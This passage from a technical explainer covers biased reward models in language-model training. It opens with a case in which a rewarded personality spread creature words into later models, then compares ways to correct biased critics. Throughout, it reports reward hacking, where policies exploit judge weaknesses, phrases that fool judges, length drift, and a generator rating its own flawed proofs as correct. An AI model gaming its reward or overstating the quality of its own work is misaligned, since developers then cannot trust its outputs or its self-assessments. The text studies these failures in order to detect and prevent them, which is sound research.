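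OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

The table separates OpenAI's measurements from the conclusions it drew.

| Measured | Inferred | Left open |
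|---|---|---|
| Nerdy gave 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions | Training for this personality was the source | The personality's instructions also encouraged such language |
| The reward tended to favour creature words in 76.2% of datasets | The reward made the words more common | Those outputs may have been more playful in other ways |
| Mentions rose in similar proportion with and without the instructions | The habit spread beyond the rewarded setting | Another part of training could have raised both |
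| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many creature words | Reused outputs reinforced the habit | The old reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly |

OpenAI's explanation is the most likely one, since it fits several separate measurements and the compounding of small bonuses described earlier would produce this kind of slow growth. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is stronger than the evidence that fine-tuning data passed the habit to the next model. Measuring how much each contributed would require training runs that left out only the reward or only the reused outputs, and OpenAI reports none.

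The drop in creature words after mid-March is weaker evidence than it seems, because withdrawing a personality that produced two-thirds of the uses of "goblin" would have reduced their number whatever had caused them to appear.

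## Methods that correct a biased critic

Most training loops need no correction for a level shift, where the critic scores every answer to a prompt too high or too low by the same amount, because comparing those answers cancels the shift. Other biases need a correction suited to their type. The table orders the main methods by what they can remove, from random errors with known rates to biases that nobody has identified yet.

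| Method | What it can remove | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the reward | Random errors at known rates | Labels to estimate the rates | Often changes only the size of the updates |
| Refit the pass mark | Threshold shift | A few hundred labels | The right mark moves as the policy changes |
| Subtract a measured bias | Lean on one known feature | Labels for that feature | Can push the policy the other way |
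| Check the critic's reasons | Invented faults | Expert grades and extra computation | Doesn't find faults the critic missed |
| Calibrate the scores | Overconfidence | About 100 labels per type of task | Fails when the mix of answers changes |
| Retrain the critic | Errors that appear as the policy changes | A second model to train | Keeps the bias of whatever scores the critic |
| Use a panel | Errors that differ between judges | Several verdicts per answer | Shared errors remain |
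| Score unfamiliar answers low | Overrating of unusual answers | Good new answers lose reward | Misses errors that all the judges share |
| Label a sample by hand | Any lean large enough to show up | Repeated expert work | Small leans escape |

### Rescaling the reward

Suppose a critic makes random errors with a known false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). If r is the critic's verdict, 1 or 0, and r* is the true reward, then

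average r = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r*

A bad answer gets FPR on average and a good one gets 1 − FNR. Solving for r* gives a corrected reward whose average equals the true reward:

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

*Noise-corrected GRPO* adapts this formula from research on learning with mislabelled data. The denominator is Youden's index. The invented lenient critic from the first section approves 95% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, so its index is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. An approval then counts as a reward of +1.11 and a rejection as −1.11. The average reward is 0.95 × 1.11 − 0.05 × 1.11 = 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones.

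In ordinary GRPO, this correction does nothing if the error rates are the same for all answers to a prompt. It multiplies every reward by 1/J and shifts it by a constant, and group normalisation cancels both changes:

(r/J − mean/J) / (standard deviation/J) = (r − mean) / standard deviation

In the version of GRPO without the division, the factor remains and multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is about 2.2 in the example. This acts mainly like a higher learning rate and a weaker anchor penalty. A developer could get the same effect by changing those two settings, without estimating any error rates.

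The correction can help more when error rates vary by subject. If J is 0.9 on algebra and 0.3 on geometry, a policy trained without the division by J learns too little from geometry. Correcting each subject separately restores the balance but also magnifies the noise in the geometry rewards.

If the rates differ between answers to the same prompt, the correction can change their ranking. Suppose the critic treats confident answers as the lenient critic above does, but approves only 55% of good hedged answers and 10% of bad ones. After correction with separate rates, an approved hedged answer counts as 2.0 and an approved confident one as 1.11. Good answers of both kinds now average 1 and bad ones 0, so the bias towards confident answers disappears. This requires labels for each kind of answer, but *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses a single pair of rates for all answers.

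The paper's results are better explained by larger updates than by the removal of bias. With AceMath-7B-RM, the harsh reward model described earlier, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%. This run used the version without the division, where the correction changes only the scale of the updates. In another run with planted errors, the correction raised accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, while training on perfect rewards reached only 65.7%. Removing errors alone shouldn't produce better results than training on rewards with no errors. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation, but a better step size would also explain the result.

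For ordinary GRPO, the paper also replaces the standard deviation of the verdicts with an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. This changes how much each prompt counts, and it raised scores by 2.2 to 2.8 points. By the algebra above, the plain correction should perform the same as no correction, but in one comparison it scored 3.65 points lower. The gains are therefore weak evidence, since runs that should be identical can differ by more than that.

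Gupta and Joshi describe another correction that needs only the false negative rate. It estimates this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the answers that a checking program rejects. When the program rejected right answers because of their format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. It failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Neither correction has been tested on false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

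### Subtracting a known bias

A bias is easiest to remove if the developer can change the feature that triggers it without changing the answer. For example, averaging the critic's judgments over both orders of a pair of answers removes position bias. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found that skipping this step lowered an ordinary judge's accuracy by 5.4 points on one benchmark and 8.8 on another. Length bias is harder to correct because changing an answer's length also changes its content.

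Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tried to remove a bias against long answers. They used the predictions of a frozen value model as the only reward for a Qwen3-4B policy. The value model had been trained on about 563,000 labelled attempts at mathematics problems to predict whether an attempt would succeed. When two answers to the same problem were both right or both wrong, it tended to give the longer one a lower score. In an early run that used the raw scores, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

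To measure the bias, the researchers grouped answers by length and calculated how far the average score at each length was from the overall average. They did this separately for right and wrong answers, because long answers really were wrong more often and the correction shouldn't hide that. They then averaged the two deviations for each length and subtracted the result from the score of every answer of that length.

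Four runs applied this correction at different strengths. Strength in the table is how much the subtracted amount varies within a group of answers, as a percentage of the score gap between right and wrong answers. The full correction had a strength of 56%. Accuracy is measured on AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Strength of correction | Change in answer length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
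|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

With the full correction, answer length still drifted, but in the opposite direction. The offsets came from the starting policy's answers, and the policy could exploit any remaining link between length and score. By the end of that run, 97% of answers hit the length limit, and the average answer stated its result 68 times, up from about twice.

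The 29.2% peak was higher than the 25.0% peak of a policy trained on true labels, but it was the best of about 25 noisy evaluations, and adjusting for that selection lowers it to 25.7%. To keep the gain, a developer would need trusted labels to know when to stop training.

Li and colleagues stopped the drift in answer length by adding a pass mark to the length correction. They used 512 labelled answers to set the mark so that the share of answers the critic approved matched the share that were correct. Scores above the mark earned no extra reward, so the policy gained little by changing answer length further. Answer length then stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps. With a pass mark but no length correction, answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps.

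The stable policy averaged 41.1% across four tests, compared with 41.8% after training on true labels and 40.0% at the start. It avoided the collapse, but even true labels added only 1.8 points, so this is a weak test of how much a policy can learn from such a reward. The pass mark also became more lenient over time. At first, the share of answers the critic approved exceeded the share that were right by at most 1 percentage point. By step 300, the gap was about 5 points, although the critic ranked answers as well as before.

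Developers can also train a judge to reject phrases that are known to fool it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found phrases that made the retrained judges approve 9% to 31% of wrong answers. The method fixes only the weaknesses that a search has found, so developers need to repeat it as new ones appear.

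### Checking the critic's reasons

A critic can give the right score for the wrong reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, dealt with this problem while training a model to write mathematical proofs, which have no final answer for a program to check. Their critic, called a verifier, read a proof, listed its faults and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. The verifier's reward for a correctly formatted response was

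1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward did not depend on the faults the verifier listed. If an expert had scored a proof 0, the verifier could earn full reward by also scoring it 0 and inventing faults. Such a verifier looks accurate in an audit of its scores, but a model that tries to fix the invented faults wastes its effort or damages sound parts of the proof.

To prevent this, the researchers trained a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults the verifier lists exist and justify its score. Mathematicians graded some of the verifier's analyses to provide the meta-verifier's training data. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with a half-justified analysis earned 0.5 instead of 1. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before.

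The same meta-verifier was used to train the verifier and to measure that improvement, so some of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's own biases. Meta-verification also improved only the reasons given for the scores, and the scores did not become more accurate.

The model that wrote the proofs, called the generator, was too lenient with itself. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed the reward to

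0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's and on the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. If the meta-verifier gives the analysis full marks, a correct proof that the generator rates as correct earns a reward of 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless and 0 if the generator rates it as perfect.

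Training alternated between the verifier and the generator. In each round, the verifier was trained first, and its weights became the starting point for the generator. The improved generator wrote proofs with subtler errors, and these proofs became new training data for the verifier. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined the abilities to verify and generate proofs.

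Labelling these new proofs by hand became slow, so the researchers automated it. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no reported faults, the proof got a 1. The system discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

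The process needs both repeated analyses and meta-verification. Suppose one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a real flaw and a 10% chance of inventing one in a sound proof. If the errors are independent, eight analyses will all miss a real flaw only 17% of the time, but at least one will invent a flaw in 57% of sound proofs. Repetition makes the critic less lenient toward flawed proofs but harsher on sound ones, and meta-verification removes that added harshness.

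The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Experts marked the proofs. Both results also depended on heavy computation, with dozens of candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. The paper doesn't report a generator trained without meta-verification, so the competition results don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

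### Calibrated rewards

A critic is *calibrated* if its scores match real frequencies, so that 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for the company FuturixAI, tested a calibrated reward from the company's own judge, a 26-billion-parameter model that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. They adjusted this probability p with the formula

reward = σ(a × log[p/(1 − p)] + b)

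where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The number b raises or lowers all the scores, and a value of a below 1 pulls overconfident scores towards the middle. The researchers fitted both numbers on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze them.

One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with four different rewards and, after 100 steps, compared the results with the untrained model on MATH-500.

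| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

FuturixAI's judge never saw the answer key but trained the policy about as well. A random reward produced almost no gain, so most of the improvement came from the judge's verdicts. But the ordinary judge was calibrated the same way, and the difference between the two judges could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that a calibrated judge can train a policy well, but it doesn't measure the effect of calibration because it didn't test the same judge uncalibrated.

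Calibration can fail when the mix of answers changes. In a second experiment, the researchers trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge gave the answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. The policy reached 74.1% when trained with the judge and 75.3% when trained with the answer key, though that gap could also be due to chance.

Some of this overconfidence arises because a smaller share of answers are right in the new set than in the set used for calibration. If a judge is calibrated on a set in which half of the answers are right, and only 17% are right in the new set, an answer it scores at 0.8 has only about a 45% chance of being right, even if the judge distinguishes right from wrong equally well in both. Refitting the formula with new labels can correct this. On programming problems, 100 labels cut the average calibration error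 from 0.142 to 0.090. Refitting adjusts the scores but doesn't help the judge detect bugs it misses.

### Retraining the critic as the policy changes

A frozen critic can become outdated because the policy stops making the mistakes the critic knows. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained both models together in a system called ECHO. The policy attempts a task, the critic writes eight different diagnoses, and the policy tries again with each one. An external reward scores every attempt. The policy learns from the scores of its new attempts, and the critic learns from how much each diagnosis improved the score:

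critic's reward = log[(1.1 − score before) / (1.1 − score after)]

This formula gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. Without this weighting, the critic has little training incentive to look for the last small flaws in a good attempt.

The experiments with ECHO covered online shopping, household tasks, simulated science experiments and web research. Freezing the critic lowered the average score by 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.3 points for Qwen3-4B. (The paper gives the second figure as 9.25, but its scores for the four tasks give an average drop of 8.3.) On the science tasks, outdated criticism was worse than none, as both models scored lower with a frozen critic than with ordinary GRPO and no critic.

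*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to writing. In their method, a judge rewards the critic only if its comment identifies a real weakness, the policy acts on the comment, and that aspect of the text improves. The researchers had found that larger critics wrote comments that looked better but hardly improved the revisions. Alternating between training the critic and the policy raised Qwen3-8B's score on a writing test from 72.3 to 76.7.

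Retraining keeps the critic up to date but doesn't remove a bias in whatever scores it. If the external reward in ECHO favours long answers, the critic gets more reward for recommending length, and the policy gets more for following that advice. The ECHO paper lists this as a limitation. The same risk applies to Kim and colleagues' system, where a judge decides whether a text has improved.

### Panels of judges

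A majority vote can cancel only the mistakes that the judges don't share. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. For votes whose errors have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that K votes are worth:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04. Even an unlimited number can't be worth more than 1/ρ.

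Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same Qwen3 judge several times on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading pairs of answers, and found a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between its errors across samples. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with a majority of three and 48.2% with a majority of five. It was a poor candidate for voting, because a majority of five independent votes, each 46.3% accurate, would have been right only about 43% of the time. But the errors of larger Qwen3 judges were also highly correlated, so repeated votes from them would have added little too.

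Combining different models helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. In that study, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Another method, which estimates what the judges' errors have in common, beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither approach has been tested as a training reward.

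A panel of judges is most useful against biases specific to one model, such as a judge's preference for its own style. Each additional judge adds cost but soon brings little further benefit. Before paying for a panel, a developer can label a small sample of answers and count how often the judges get the same ones wrong.

### Deliberate pessimism

Critics tend to be least reliable on answers unlike those they were trained on. In the value-model experiments, Li and colleagues cut off all answers at 1,024 tokens. Fewer than 1% were finished, and the critic's average score was about 0.4 higher than the fraction of answers that were correct. Training on these scores lowered accuracy on full-length answers from 49.1% to 39.1%. This is *over-optimisation*, in which a policy raises the critic's score at the expense of the true reward.

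A pessimistic critic gives unfamiliar answers a lower score than its best estimate. One way to do this is to ask several critics and treat disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity:

pessimistic score = average score − k × standard deviation of the scores

where k sets how cautious the critic is. The table shows an invented example with three critics and k = 1.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Pessimistic score |
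|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and fairly good | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unusual, and fools two critics | 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Unusual and excellent | 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Pessimism removes the reward for exploiting errors in two of the critics, but it also ranks the excellent answer below the familiar one. The policy then learns to avoid a method it should have explored further. Lowering k reduces this problem but also weakens the protection. An anchor penalty has a similar effect because it discourages answers that the reference policy would rarely produce, even when the critics' scores agree.

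Pessimism fails when the critics share an error, because their scores are then similar and the penalty is small. It also has no effect if every answer to a prompt is equally unfamiliar, since GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which cancels any deduction shared by the whole group. It might therefore have done little in the 1,024-token experiment, where almost no finished answers were available for comparison.

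DeepSeekMath-V2's labelling process uses a more selective form of pessimism. It keeps the lowest score any analysis gave, but only after the meta-verifier confirms the fault behind it, so a proof doesn't lose marks just for being unusual. This works because someone can point to a specific fault in a proof and check it, which is harder to do with a poem or a piece of advice. None of the ten families of remedies that Gupta and Joshi compare is deliberate pessimism, so their survey doesn't measure how its benefits compare with its drawbacks in practice.

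### What a small set of trusted labels can detect

All of these methods can leave a bias that the developer didn't anticipate. The remaining safeguard is to have people or an exact checker label some of the policy's current answers, then compare those labels with the critic's verdicts.

A small sample of labelled answers is enough to detect a large problem with a critic. In the judge-hacking experiment described earlier, the share of wrong answers that the 7B judge accepted rose from 16% to 47%. Fifty labelled wrong answers from each stage would be enough to detect this increase, which is about three and a half times the expected sampling error. With 100 good and 100 bad answers, a developer can estimate a Youden's index of 0.45 to within about 0.11. Rad and colleagues recommend making this estimate early, because more training can't fix a reward whose index is zero or negative.

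Such a check misses small biases. If a critic slightly favours a phrase that appears in 1% of answers, a random sample of 100 answers will contain only about one example, yet the bias can compound over many rounds. Developers can look for it with less effort by counting features in unlabelled answers. If a phrase rises from 1% to 2.7% of answers, its count in a sample of 10,000 rises from about 100 to 270. Developers can then label answers with and without the phrase to find out whether the critic overrates it.

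Choosing which answers to label also helps. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labels for 20% of the problems kept a self-rewarding model from collapsing, but only when the researchers chose the problems deliberately rather than at random. For the leaky programming tests described earlier, the audit before training needed only 16 answers per problem, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the undeserved rewards.

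Correcting a critic's bias during training takes many more labels than detecting it. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed when a perfect grader replaced the critic on every tenth step. Preventing a collapse required the perfect grader on every second step, and even then the policy kept using the phrase that fooled the faulty critic. Li and colleagues gave true labels to a random half of their policy's answers. By the end of training, the rewards exceeded the true success rate by 1.3 points, compared with about 5 points without labels. On the half that the critic still scored, the excess was 2.6 points, so the true labels had also made the policy exploit the critic less.
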